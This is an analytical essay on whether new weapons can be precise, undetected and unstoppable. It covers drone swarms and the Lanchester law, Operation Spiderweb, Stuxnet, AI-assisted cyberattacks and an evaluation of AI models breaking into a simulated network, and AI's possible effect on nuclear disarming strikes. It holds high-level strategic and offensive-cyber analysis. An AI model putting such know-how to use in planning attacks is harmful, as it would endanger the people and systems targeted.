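The result comes from the Lanchester square law, which the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out during the First World War. Let A and B be the numbers of aircraft on two sides, and let a and b be the rates at which one aircraft on each side destroys enemies. Side A then loses aircraft at the rate bB, and side B loses them at the rate aA. If both fight to the end, side A wins when

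aA² > bB²

Numbers are squared because a bigger force fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's fire over more aircraft. If 100 aircraft fight 50 of equal quality, the larger side destroys all 50 and has √(100² − 50²), or about 87, still flying, so it loses about 13.

In RAND's example, the excellent fighters have a fighting strength of 9 × 300² = 810,000, and the simple ones have 950² = 902,500. The simple side wins with about 300 aircraft left. It needed just over three times as many aircraft to overcome a ninefold disadvantage in lethality.

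RAND took the figure of nine from a comparison of the Me 262, the German jet fighter of 1944–45, with the American P-51D, and treated it as about the largest advantage anyone can expect over a capable opponent. China's crewed J-20 might cost 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie. At that ratio, 950 of the cheaper aircraft cost about as much as 200 J-20s, and the side that wins through numbers also spends a third less. RAND thinks this is new, because in the past a side that relied on numbers usually had to spend more overall.

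The law assumes that every aircraft can fire at any enemy throughout the battle. If the aircraft fight a series of duels instead, strength is quality multiplied by numbers, not by numbers squared. The excellent side's strength is then 9 × 300 = 2,700 against 950, and it wins with almost 200 fighters left. In real battles, strength may depend on numbers raised to a power between 1 and 2. In RAND's example, the simple side wins only if that power is above about 1.9. If both sides spent the same amount, the simple side would have 1,410 aircraft and could win with any power above about 1.4.

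The history of air combat gives little support to RAND's point. Horwood, MacKay and Price, writing in the Royal Air Force's journal, tested Lanchester's square law on data from several air campaigns and found that air combat does not follow it. The results depended instead on which side was attacking. The Me 262 also fits the argument poorly, because American pilots often caught the jets while they were taking off or landing, which Lanchester's equations leave out.

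The law fits one-way attack drones even less well, since each drone can attack only once. *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, published by the US Army War College, contrasts the law with equations for salvo combat by Wayne Hughes, an American naval officer. In their simplest form, the damage depends on the number of missiles that arrive minus the number the defender can stop. An attack therefore achieves nothing until it exceeds the defender's limit, after which every extra missile hits, much as in the example of the 100 drones.

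RAND's broader conclusion does not depend on the square law, because cheap, accurate weapons make numbers more valuable under Hughes's equations too. But the advantage goes to whichever side can make more weapons, and a defender can mass-produce cheap interceptors just as an attacker can mass-produce drones. Another RAND paper, *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution* (Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), suggests that large numbers of expendable drones could help the US military deter an opponent with bigger forces.

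### Do attackers have a lasting advantage?

The defender has to protect every city and power station because the attacker chooses when and where to strike. Russia made most of Ukraine's interceptor drones too slow just by fitting its own drones with a faster engine. Russia also has the money to continue. According to Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, Russian documents show plans to spend $12 billion on jet drones and loitering munitions in 2027 (Zoria (2026), in *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%*). Ukraine is very short of Patriot missiles, and in November 2026 Zelenskyy complained that the United States was giving priority to the Middle East (UA.News' *Ukraine intercepts 70% of jet-powered drones* (2026)).

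Defenders have adapted quickly too. Ukraine raised its interception rate against jet-powered drones from 55 to 77 per cent in about two months, mostly with fighter aircraft, guns and existing missiles, while engineers were still testing faster interceptor drones. Jet-powered drones are faster than propeller-driven Shaheds but also more expensive. If Russia has to keep improving its drones, they will gradually become small cruise missiles and cost about as much.

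How well defences work depends on the weapon. Against slow drones, a defender with good radar, trained crews and cheap interceptors already has the advantage. Against jets, neither side has a clear advantage yet. Ballistic missiles favour the attacker, at least until factories make many more interceptors or the defender destroys the launchers. Even a defence that stopped nine out of ten missiles would be inadequate if they were nuclear.

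Better AI would probably help both attackers and defenders. It would make jamming less useful and attacks better coordinated. But an interceptor's software can recognise its target fairly easily, since a drone against an empty sky is much simpler to recognise than a truck under a camouflage net. Phoenix's complaint suggests that the software was not good enough in early 2026, but it may improve quickly.

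High interception rates have not discouraged attackers much, which matters for deterrence by denial. If Ukraine stops 90 per cent of Russia's $35,000 drones, each one that gets through has cost Russia $350,000. An American Tomahawk cruise missile costs about $3.5 million, though it carries a far larger warhead. Ukraine would have to stop 99 per cent of the drones before each successful one cost Russia as much as a Tomahawk. The aviation expert Bohdan Dolintse estimates that Ukraine now stops 95 to 99 per cent of the slower drones (UNN's *Ukraine intercepts up to 99% of Russian attack drones* (2026)), although the General Staff's figure is 91 per cent. Russia has kept attacking and has responded by building faster drones.

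## Could one weapon have all three properties at once?

A weapon can be precise, undetected and unstopped in a particular attack. Ukraine came close in June 2025, when it smuggled small drones into Russia by truck and destroyed about a dozen military aircraft at their airfields. But Russia had not prepared for that kind of attack. No publicly known weapon has kept all three properties against an opponent who knew about it and had time to respond, partly because improving one property often makes another worse.

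### How the properties combine

An attack succeeds if the weapon finds its target and hits it, and the defender doesn't stop it first. The chance of success is

f × h × (1 − d × s)

where f is the chance of finding the target, h is the chance of hitting it once found, d is the chance that the defender detects the weapon in time and s is the chance that the defender then stops it. If f and h are both 0.9, and d and s are both 0.5, the chance of success is 0.81 × 0.75, or about 0.61.

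The table shows what an attacker gains by perfecting each property.

| Weapon | f and h | d | s | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 61% |
| Perfectly precise | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 75% |
| Undetectable | 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 | 81% |
| Impossible to stop | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 81% |
| Undetectable and impossible to stop | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 81% |
| All three | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

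Defenders can't shoot at a weapon they can't detect, so making an undetectable weapon unstoppable adds nothing. An attacker therefore needs precision and only one of the other two properties. Neither of those has to be perfect if the weapon is both fairly hard to detect and fairly hard to stop. If defenders detect one weapon in five and stop one in five of those, they stop only 4 per cent of the weapons.

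Nothing can replace precision in the same way. Germany's V-2 rockets fell on London in 1944 and 1945 faster than sound, so people on the ground heard nothing until they exploded, and the British could not shoot them down. But they often missed by several kilometres, so Germany could use them against a city but not against a particular factory.

Modern submarine-launched nuclear missiles probably come closest to having all three properties. They are much more accurate than earlier ones, and no country can reliably stop a large number of them. The submarine is hidden, but satellites can detect the missile's launch, so the victim gets some warning.

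The formula covers one weapon and one target. If an attacker has to destroy ten targets and uses one weapon on each, with a 61 per cent chance of success every time, it will destroy all ten less than 1 per cent of the time. To have a 90 per cent chance of destroying all ten, it needs about a 99 per cent chance against each. A weapon that is very good for a raid may therefore be useless for an attack that has to destroy every target at once.

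### Why the properties conflict

The formula treats the four chances as separate, but a designer who improves one may worsen another. Suppose a missile can search for its target with a camera or with radar. Radar raises the chance of finding the target from 70 to 90 per cent. Unfortunately for the attacker, defenders can pick up the radar's signal, so their chance of detecting the missile rises from 20 to 60 per cent. If the missile hits 90 per cent of the targets it finds, the better choice depends on how good the defenders are at shooting it down:

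| Chance that defenders stop a missile they have detected | Success with camera | Success with radar |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 71% |
| 50% | 57% | 57% |
| 90% | 52% | 37% |

A drone's radio link can also give it away, and so can its size. A larger drone has room for more fuel and explosives, so it can fly further and do more damage, but it is easier to see and shows up better on radar. A faster weapon gives defenders less time to react but usually gives off more heat.

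Using many drones makes it easier to get past defences but harder to achieve surprise. If a defender has a 2 per cent chance of noticing any one drone, and the chances are independent, it has an 87 per cent chance of noticing at least one of a hundred. The attacker can reduce this risk by hiding the drones together, but the defender may then find them all at once.

Secrecy also makes a weapon less reliable. Engineers need to test a new weapon and troops need to practise with it, but every test gives foreign satellites and spies another chance to learn about it.

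Autonomy eases some of these conflicts, though it doesn't make explosives lighter. A drone that steers itself with a camera doesn't need radar or a radio link, and a group of them can arrive together by following a timetable. But the software has to identify the target without help, and nobody can call the drone back if the target turns out to be a school. Drones that keep radio silence also cannot share which targets they have already hit.

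### Operation Spiderweb

On 1 June 2025, the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) attacked five airbases deep inside Russia with FPV drones. *Operation Spiderweb* (2025), by the defence intelligence company Janes, describes 18 months of planning. The SBU smuggled drones and explosives into Russia and used wooden containers that were assembled there and had roofs that opened by remote control. According to Ukrainian officials, trucks carried 117 drones near the bases.

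The trucks resolved two of the conflicts above. Small drones could reach targets thousands of kilometres from Ukraine because the trucks carried them to within a few kilometres, and many drones could travel unseen because Russian police saw only the trucks. Anyone nearby could see the drones once they took off, but by then the defenders had very little time to respond.

Ukraine initially claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, but independent analysts compared videos of the attack with satellite images and found fewer losses. TWZ's *Confirmed Losses Of Russian Aircraft Mount After Ukrainian Drone Assault* (2025) reviews the evidence for each air base. The Insider's *Operation Spiderweb* reports a somewhat higher count.

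| Source | Russian aircraft |
|---|---|
| SBU | 41 hit |
| Andriy Kovalenko, a Ukrainian security official | At least 13 destroyed |
| TWZ | 10 or 11 bombers destroyed, and probably a transport aircraft |
| Janes | 12 destroyed, 2 damaged, 8 possibly damaged |
| The Insider | 15 destroyed, from satellite images; up to 23, from drone footage |

The claims and counts are partly compatible, because a drone can hit an aircraft without destroying it. TWZ notes that some warheads may have failed to explode, and that shrapnel damage may not show up even in sharp satellite images. Cloud also delayed the first clear pictures, which gave Russia time to remove wreckage and move aircraft.

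The results varied widely from base to base. Janes counted five destroyed aircraft at Olenegorsk, in the far north, and TWZ counted seven at Belaya, in Siberia. Those two bases account for all 12 losses in Janes' total. Satellite images showed no obvious damage at Dyagilevo. Drones reached two radar planes at Ivanovo, but these may already have been out of service, since at least one was missing some of its engines. The attack on Ukrainka failed because the munitions exploded on the way there.

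Twelve aircraft for 117 drones is about one aircraft for every ten drones, which shows that an operation can succeed even if most of its weapons achieve nothing. Ukraine needed only some of its drones to get through to destroy bombers that Russia cannot replace, because production ended decades ago. The ratio doesn't measure the drones' accuracy, since some never reached a base and several may have hit the same aircraft.

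AI seems to have played a minor part. Footage of the controls shows software that can fly a drone along a planned route and send data over mobile phone networks, so Janes thinks the pilots may have been in Ukraine. They probably took manual control near the target. The SBU said some drones lost their signal and completed the mission using AI, but TWZ could not confirm this. Russian crews had laid tyres on some aircraft to confuse weapons that compare a camera picture with a stored image, but tyres are unlikely to fool a human pilot.

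People chose the targets, got the explosives across the border and found a way to park the trucks near the bases without arousing suspicion. AI could speed up some of this work, such as studying satellite images, but the smuggling would still depend on people whom the Russian authorities could catch.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, a computer worm that involved no AI, sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, although neither has officially admitted responsibility. It made the plant's centrifuges spin at damaging speeds while showing the operators recordings of normal readings. Staff could see that centrifuges were breaking but not why. Outside analysts estimate that Stuxnet wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges, roughly a tenth of those installed.

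Stuxnet's effects were precise. It infected about 100,000 computers but left almost all of them unharmed, because it did damage only when it found equipment set up like the equipment at Natanz.

But the worm's spread eventually exposed it. The plant's control systems had no internet connection, so the worm had to move between computers and USB sticks until somebody carried it inside. Each extra infection made it more likely to reach the plant but also more likely to be noticed, so spreading raised both f and d in the formula. In June 2010, a small security firm in Belarus found the worm while investigating why a customer's computers kept restarting.

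Researchers then analyzed Stuxnet's code and published what they found, and software companies issued fixes. Iran replaced the broken centrifuges and went on to enrich more uranium. So Stuxnet was precise throughout, but it was hidden for only a few years at most and was easy to stop once defenders had a copy. The ease of copying software helps the attacker at first, but after discovery it helps the defenders, who can send the same fix to every computer.

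### AI-assisted cyberattacks in 2026

Cyber weapons are the most plausible candidates for having all three properties because they avoid several of the trade-offs that limit drones and missiles. They carry no fuel or explosives, and using more copies does not put more objects in the sky.

The cyber wonder weapon that Mitre described, a "splendid first cyber strike", would prevent the enemy from launching a cyberattack in return. Mitre did not suggest that it would also stop the enemy from retaliating with missiles or bombers. Even preventing a cyberattack would be hard. If the enemy has ten separate hacking units and the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of disabling each, the attacker has only a 60 per cent chance of disabling them all. A unit that keeps its tools on disconnected laptops would be even harder to reach.

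AI has nonetheless become much better at breaking into networks. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published results from its hardest simulated network. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models broke in without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had not planted a route for them to find. In April, an Anthropic model had become the first to complete an easier test, an attack on a small, weakly defended network.

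The attacks were also cheap. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost as $168 and its median time as 15.4 hours. At that price, a thousand attempts would cost about as much as five Shahed drones.

The test is much weaker evidence of whether the models could stay hidden or withstand a response. The network had automated protection, but no person or AI system investigated its alarms. The institute had also switched off the models' safeguards. One of the usual Windows security features was missing, the software lacked recent updates, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than intended. The test mostly measured f and h in the formula, and it kept s low by leaving out the people who would normally respond.

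Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the results did not show that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But he thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. A weapon that a capable team would stop could still succeed on a network that nobody monitors.

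Real attacks increased later than many people feared. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported in September that software makers had issued fixes at record rates since June, but attacks had not risen comparably. The NCSC's Dave Chismon still expected attackers to benefit more in the short term, because automated defences were not mature enough to rely on. By November, the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

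These attacks were neither unstoppable nor undetectable. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the NCSC's finding that good security practice can prevent "nearly everything" it has seen. The weaknesses exploited were not new, but AI let attackers search faster and more thoroughly, so they could find in minutes a forgotten key that might otherwise have gone unnoticed for years. The searching also made so much noise on the network that defenders could easily detect it. This is another example of the conflict between searching and staying hidden, though the agency warned that future tools might be designed for stealth.

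This finding is limited because the NCSC can count only the attacks that it or the victims noticed. A government that had built a stealthy cyber weapon would probably save it for a war. The finding is therefore reassuring about ordinary attacks but tells us little about the best hidden ones. The advice can also prevent attacks only if organisations follow it, and many don't.

In its annual review, the agency expected AI to scale up existing techniques more than to find new vulnerabilities, according to Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks*. But the same article describes governments and companies rushing to fix two critical flaws that researchers had found with AI in a programming language used by 70 per cent of websites. AI can evidently find new flaws too, though attackers have so far had little need for them because the old ones still work.

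### Broken codes

The cryptographic weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in December 2026 come closer to a hidden and unstoppable weapon. The companies said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found flaws in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so an ordinary patch cannot fix them and users have to move to a different method.

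An eavesdropper who can break a code can be almost undetectable, because they can copy encrypted messages from a cable without disturbing them and decode them elsewhere. If the victim later changes the code, the eavesdropper can still read messages recorded before the change. The companies have not said how practical such attacks would be with the weaknesses they found, and they are keeping their methods secret.

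Defenders have a head start in this case because a replacement already exists. The weaknesses do not affect the American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is newer encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies plan to finish switching their own systems to it in the first half of 2027. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks* reports that the US National Security Agency called the discoveries a "significant threat", though the companies saw no immediate danger to the public.

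Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, confirmed that a new and "valid" discovery affected algorithms now in use. But Whitehouse also said that post-quantum methods already protected 70 per cent of British internet traffic, according to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*. Britain aims to switch its highest-priority services to these methods by 2031 and everything else by 2035. A rival that found a practical attack in 2027 could therefore have several years to use it against systems that had not yet switched.

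### Software with fewer holes

Defenders can also use AI to remove weaknesses before anyone exploits them. The most ambitious approach is to prove mathematically that a program cannot misbehave in certain ways and have a computer check every step of the proof. In 2009, researchers in Australia completed such a proof for seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code, after around 20 person-years of work. In a later project run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, engineers installed seL4 on an unmanned helicopter and gave professional hackers control of part of its computer, but the hackers could not take over the rest.

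Proving that a program is safe is a lot like proving a theorem, so AI's progress in mathematics should make it much easier. The ease of search that helps attackers find flaws would then also help defenders find proofs, since proofs are easy to check. Once defenders prove that a program lacks a certain kind of flaw, attackers can't find one no matter how many times they search.

But a proof covers only the properties that someone thought to prove, and it may assume that the hardware works perfectly. It doesn't stop an employee from giving away a password or protect old software that nobody has checked. Most of the attacks the NCSC sees succeed because of basic oversights, which owners could fix today without proofs.

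### Weapons that people once called unstoppable

In 1932, the British politician Stanley Baldwin told Parliament that "the bomber will always get through". This was sensible at the time, because fighters could not reliably find bombers before they attacked. Three years later, British scientists showed that radio waves could detect aircraft, and by 1940 a network of radar stations was directing fighters towards German bombers. Germany lost so many aircraft that it largely gave up daylight raids on Britain. Baldwin was still partly right, because bombers got through at night, and the raids of 1940 and 1941 killed more than 40,000 civilians.

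The defence worked even though most bombers survived each raid. An air force that loses 5 per cent of its aircraft on every mission has only 28 per cent of the original aircraft left after 25 missions. The same loss rate helps a defender less against drones and missiles. They don't come back anyway, so destroying 5 per cent of them only makes each successful strike about 5 per cent more expensive.

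The German U-boat nearly cut Britain's supply lines in both world wars. Generous and colleagues call it "lethal in its time but not so today". In the Second World War, it was a severe threat for less than four years. By May 1943, Allied convoys had better escorts, radar and long-range aircraft, and Germany lost about 40 U-boats that month. Its navy then withdrew most of the others from the North Atlantic.

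Radio contributed to the U-boats' defeat. They hunted in groups, and their commanders coordinated attacks by radio. The Allies used the transmissions to work out where the submarines were, and codebreakers could often read the messages. A captain who stayed silent would have been harder to find but could not have called the other boats to a convoy.

Stealth aircraft kept their advantage for longer. The American F-117, whose shape and coating reflected very little radar back to its source, first fought in 1989. In 1991 it flew almost 1,300 missions against Iraq without a loss. In March 1999, a Serbian crew shot one down with a missile system designed around 1960, helped by the predictable routes American pilots had flown. The loss proved that a stealth aircraft could be vulnerable, but it didn't prove that stealth had stopped working, and the Serbs never shot down another F-117.

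| Weapon | When its advantage was greatest | What reduced it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bomber | 1932, when Baldwin spoke | Radar and fighters, by 1940 | About 8 years, by day |
| U-boat | 1939–1943 | Escorts, aircraft, radar and codebreaking | Under 4 years |
| F-117 | From its first combat in 1989 | Old radar and missiles, used skilfully | Over 9 years before the first loss |
| Nuclear ballistic missile | Since the late 1950s | Nothing, against a large attack | More than 65 years so far |

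People remember the predictions in the first three cases because they failed, so those cases don't show that every weapon is eventually countered. Nuclear missiles are a clear exception. They have kept their advantage because a defence must stop nearly all of them to be much use, whereas the British in 1940 only had to inflict losses too heavy for the bombing to continue. A type of weapon can also regain its advantage after being defeated. Nuclear-powered submarines, which can stay underwater for months, are far harder to find than U-boats, which had to surface regularly.

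### "Impossible to stop" and "not stopped the first time"

One successful attack is weak evidence that a weapon is unstoppable, because a weapon that defenders can stop half the time will often succeed on its first use. Ten successes in a row would be much stronger evidence, since that weapon would have only about a one in a thousand chance of achieving them. The F-117's repeated successes over Iraq are therefore stronger evidence than Operation Spiderweb, which happened once.

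Defenders also learn between attacks. Suppose they have a 10 per cent chance of detecting a new weapon and a 50 per cent chance of stopping it once detected. With f and h at 0.9, the first attack has a 77 per cent chance of success. If the defenders then raise both chances to 90 per cent, the next attack has only a 15 per cent chance. Russia could respond to Spiderweb by searching trucks, building shelters and spreading its bombers across more bases. TWZ saw no quick fix, and thought that spreading the bombers out would make them less useful against Ukraine. Even a countermeasure that stops the next attack can therefore leave the defender worse off than before.

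Some attacks only need to work once. A government that could destroy an enemy's ability to respond would not care if the weapon was useless the next day. But it would have to rely on a weapon it had never used against a real opponent. Trying the weapon on a few targets first would show whether it worked, but might also alert the enemy. This problem is especially severe for a cyberattack, because the victim may unknowingly defeat it at any time by changing a password or updating its software.

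How long a surprise lasts depends on what the defender has to change. A company can fix an ordinary software flaw within hours of learning about it. Military hardware takes much longer to change. Generous and colleagues note that construction of the first of a new class of American missile submarines began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and that even modest changes to nuclear warheads typically take a decade. They worry that AI could help an adversary find new weaknesses faster than the United States can modify its forces. A way of tracking submarines could therefore remain useful for years after navies learned of it, even if they knew exactly what to change.

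## Could AI make a disarming nuclear strike possible?

A disarming strike is a counterforce strike that leaves the victim unable to retaliate. As far as is publicly known, no country could carry one out against the United States, Russia or China today. AI could help an attacker with every part of the task, and one analyst expects it to make the whole attack affordable by the mid-2030s. But the attacker would have to complete several hard tasks within minutes, without a full rehearsal, and the victim could counter many of the new threats with fairly simple measures. So large arsenals will probably survive, though small ones are in more danger.

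### What an attacker would have to do at once

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, lists six requirements. The attacker would have to

- prevent launch on warning, which means firing missiles when sensors detect an attack, before any warhead has landed,
- find and destroy the victim's missile submarines,
- find and destroy its mobile launchers,
- destroy its silos,
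- intercept the missiles that survive,
- overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons.

The attacker has to deal with submarines, launchers and silos almost simultaneously, because the victim can fire whatever the attacker leaves until later.

Success at one task can make up for some failure at another. For example, a country with good missile defences can tolerate missing a few launchers. But missing one submarine could be disastrous, since it may carry up to 200 warheads.

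Pimpale's longer essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, argues that a disarming strike would be easiest as a surprise attack in peacetime. Russia and China then keep their mobile launchers in garrisons and their bombers at known airfields, and have only a handful of submarines at sea. In a crisis, the launchers disperse and more submarines sail, so the attacker has far more to find.

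### The chance of destroying every target

Suppose an attacker has to destroy 200 targets and has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, its chance of destroying all of them is 0.99 to the power of 200, or about 13 per cent.

| Chance of destroying each target | Chance of destroying all 200 | Average number of survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Less than one in a billion | 20 |
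| 99% | 13% | 2 |
| 99.9% | 82% | 0.2 |
| 99.99% | 98% | 0.02 |

Smaller arsenals are much more vulnerable. An attacker with a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 20 targets would destroy all of them 82 per cent of the time.

The result depends heavily on whether each target's survival is independent of the others'. In the next table, each target still has a 99 per cent chance of being destroyed and two still survive on average, but some targets survive or are destroyed together.

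| How the 200 targets fail | Chance of destroying all 200 | Survivors when the strike falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 13% | Usually a few |
| In ten groups of 20 | 90% | 20 or more |
| All together | 99% | 200 |

Real targets probably fall somewhere in between. One breakthrough in detection could expose every submarine at sea, which would raise the chance of complete success far above 13 per cent. Many targets could also survive because of a single error. For example, if an AI system has learned to recognise missile launchers from pictures of military parades, a new kind of cover might hide them all.

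An attacker that relies on a single method has a better chance of total success than one that uses several, but a mistake about that method could leave the victim's whole arsenal intact. Any attacker must also succeed at several different tasks, which lowers its overall chance of success. An attacker with a 90 per cent chance of destroying all the submarines, the same chance for the launchers and for the silos, and the same chance of preventing launch on warning would succeed at all four only 66 per cent of the time, if the chances are independent.

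### Accuracy and sensors before AI

Concern about disarming strikes is older than modern AI. Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argued that better accuracy and sensors were already undermining the ways countries protect their nuclear weapons. Their Belfer Center policy brief, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, estimates that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 per cent chance by 2017.

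If warheads fail independently, the United States would have needed 49 of the 1985 warheads for a 99 per cent chance of destroying one silo, but only two of the later ones. With four of the later warheads per silo, or 800 in all, it would have a 98 per cent chance of destroying all 200 silos. The United States has about 1,800 warheads deployed on missiles and bombers.

Accuracy also helps reduce fratricide, in which the explosion of one warhead destroys or deflects the next one heading for the same target. Ludvik (2017) summarises the reasoning in *Article Review 88*. When warheads often missed, a near miss could leave the silo standing and spoil the follow-up attack. If modern warheads either hit or fail in flight, the attacker can assign several to each silo, because a second is needed only when the first has not exploded.

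More accurate warheads can also be smaller, and they can explode high enough to cause little fallout. Pimpale's longer essay cites a 1986 study which estimated that an attack on American missile silos with large warheads would cause 100,000 to 200,000 deaths from the blasts and 2.2 to 14.9 million from fallout. Pimpale thinks that very accurate, low-yield weapons could reduce the toll of a disarming strike to tens of thousands, which might weaken the taboo against using nuclear weapons. This estimate is optimistic, because many targets are not remote silos. The same study estimated that blasts at bomber bases, which tend to be closer to cities, would kill 4.2 to 6.7 million people.

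Lieber and Press's evidence on sensors is weaker than their evidence on accuracy. They analysed how much of North Korea's road network modern sensors could watch, but acknowledged in a footnote that the results did not carry over directly to Russia or to China, which is about 80 times as large as North Korea. They had to rely on Cold War history for submarines because current capabilities are secret. Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas, in *New Era or New Error?* (2019), objected that Lieber and Press gave no technically valid basis for their judgement about American missile submarines.

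### Pimpale's argument about cost

Pimpale argues that disarming strikes have been out of reach because of cost rather than physics. By the mid-2030s, AI could cut the cost of developing and manufacturing military hardware by a factor of ten. A country with a large lead in AI could then afford enough satellites, underwater drones and interceptors to attempt a disarming strike, while its rival's costs stayed the same.

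This argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which here is the price of an interceptor divided by the price of the missile it stops. If an extra missile costs $1 million and the interceptor costs $10 million, the ratio is 10 and the defender loses by trying to keep up. Pimpale imagines the price of the interceptor falling a hundredfold, to $100,000, while the missile still costs $1 million, which brings the ratio down to 0.1. But Pimpale forecasts only a tenfold fall, which would bring the ratio to 1, where neither side gains by building more.

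Even a tenfold fall in costs looks ambitious on Pimpale's own evidence, the accounts of the American rocket companies Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. They spend 28 to 48 per cent of their money on research and development, 21 to 22 per cent on administration and sales, and the remaining 31 to 51 per cent on producing and launching rockets. If AI did all the research, development, administration and sales for free, total costs would fall by a factor of only two to three. A tenfold fall would also require AI to cut production and launch costs by about two-thirds to four-fifths.

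Pimpale expects some of that, because production includes office work and because many components cost far more than their materials. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Most of the difference is the cost of research and testing, spread over very few units. This supports Pimpale's point, but the difference is partly due to small orders. A factory making 100,000 identical interceptors would already spread its research costs thinly, so AI could save less on each one.

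Pimpale's forecast of AI progress may be too cautious. It expected AI to complete software tasks lasting several days in the early 2030s, but by late 2026 leading models could often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Even so, Pimpale accepts that experiments would still take time and that mass production relies on practical knowledge AI may lack. The longer essay estimates that a country would need two to five years to prepare a disarming strike after gaining a sufficient lead in AI.

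The security analysts Winter-Levy and Lalwani are more sceptical. In a 2025 article for Foreign Affairs and their March 2026 interview with Rodriguez for 80,000 Hours, they argued that AI will probably not end nuclear deterrence, because countries will respond to each improvement in detection, often cheaply. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) are unsure, but suggest that nuclear weapons may resist advanced AI partly because they are primitive. The first ones contained no computing equipment, so there was nothing to hack.

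### Submarines

Navies mostly find submarines by listening for them, because water blocks light and radar. Only low-frequency sound travels far, and the sea distorts it. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another underwater.

Pimpale's plan is to search for submarines with satellites. A moving submarine can leave a faint wake on the surface, which radar satellites can detect in some conditions. Satellites with lasers might detect even a stationary submarine down to about 200 metres, but only in clear weather. Since both methods give only glimpses, underwater drones would have to follow each submarine once a satellite had found it. AI could help by combining the faint satellite signals with sonar and magnetic readings, and by steering the drones.

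Searching all the world's oceans this way would take more than a million drones, even if each could detect a quiet submarine 10 kilometres away, which is probably generous. False alarms would also make the search difficult, as they do for any ocean search. Waiting outside the enemy's ports and following each submarine as it leaves would take far fewer drones, and the United States did something similar in the Cold War. Soviet submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, to reach the open Atlantic. According to the Belfer Center's brief, the United States at times trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol.

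This is the best historical evidence that submarines can lose their protection. But Winter-Levy points out that the American advantage was never enough for a disarming strike, and that quieter submarines eventually reduced it. Russian and Chinese submarines now tend to operate closer to home, where their navies' sensors and ships can protect them. Those navies could also jam the trackers, play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers as decoys, or attack any drone they caught following a submarine.

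Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who worked through many of these moves and countermoves and expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. Most of the relevant data are secret, so neither side can be very confident. But the attacker's job is harder, because it must know where every submarine is at the same moment.

### Mobile launchers

AI looks more useful against mobile launchers, because it can search the satellite pictures and intercepted signals that analysts have no time to examine. Many of these vehicles have appeared in public parades, so plenty of pictures are available to train the software.

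An attacker doesn't need to know exactly where a launcher is if it can bombard the whole area where the launcher might be. Most unclassified models of a disarming strike assume that the attacker would do this. AI could therefore help the attacker just by narrowing down the area.

The area in which a launcher could be hiding grows quickly after the last sighting. A launcher moving at 30 kilometres per hour could be anywhere within 5 kilometres after ten minutes, an area of about 79 square kilometres. At 60 kilometres per hour, the area is 314 square kilometres. Doubling the speed quadruples the area, and so does doubling the time since the last sighting. Roads and rough ground reduce the area in practice, but this growth explains why Winter-Levy lists faster driving among the defender's simple responses, although it also makes accidents more likely.

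A country could also use decoys, tunnels and netting over roads, which are equally simple. In a crisis it could attack the satellites, although that might start the war it was hoping to avoid. It can do most of this without AI as good as its opponent's.

Pimpale's strongest point is that none of these measures protects a launcher parked in its garrison when the attack comes. A country that feared a surprise attack could keep more launchers on the move in peacetime, but this costs money and again increases the risk of accidents. Heavy bombardment of large areas would also raise the death toll above Pimpale's low figure, because small, accurate warheads work only if the attacker knows exactly where the target is.

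### Launch on warning and command networks

Silos cannot move, so the best way to protect their missiles from accurate warheads may be to launch them before the warheads arrive. For this to work, sensors have to detect the attack and send the data to leaders, who have to understand it and order a response. Crews have to carry out the order, and the missiles have to get far enough away. If any of these stages is seriously delayed, the victim could lose its silos.

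A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. Missiles fired on a low path from a submarine near the coast could arrive in about ten minutes. Lieber and Press assumed in an earlier article that Russian leaders would need at least 15 minutes to absorb a warning and respond. If that is right, an attacker without AI could already, in some cases, strike before the other side can launch on warning. Pimpale calls this the part of a disarming strike that depends least on AI.

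Countries may not launch on warning anyway. A senior White House official said in 1997 that American policy was to wait for actual detonations before retaliating, and false alarms are a good reason for that caution. One night in 1980, Zbigniew Brzezinski, the US National Security Advisor, was about to telephone President Carter to report hundreds of approaching missiles when he learned in a second call that the warning was false.

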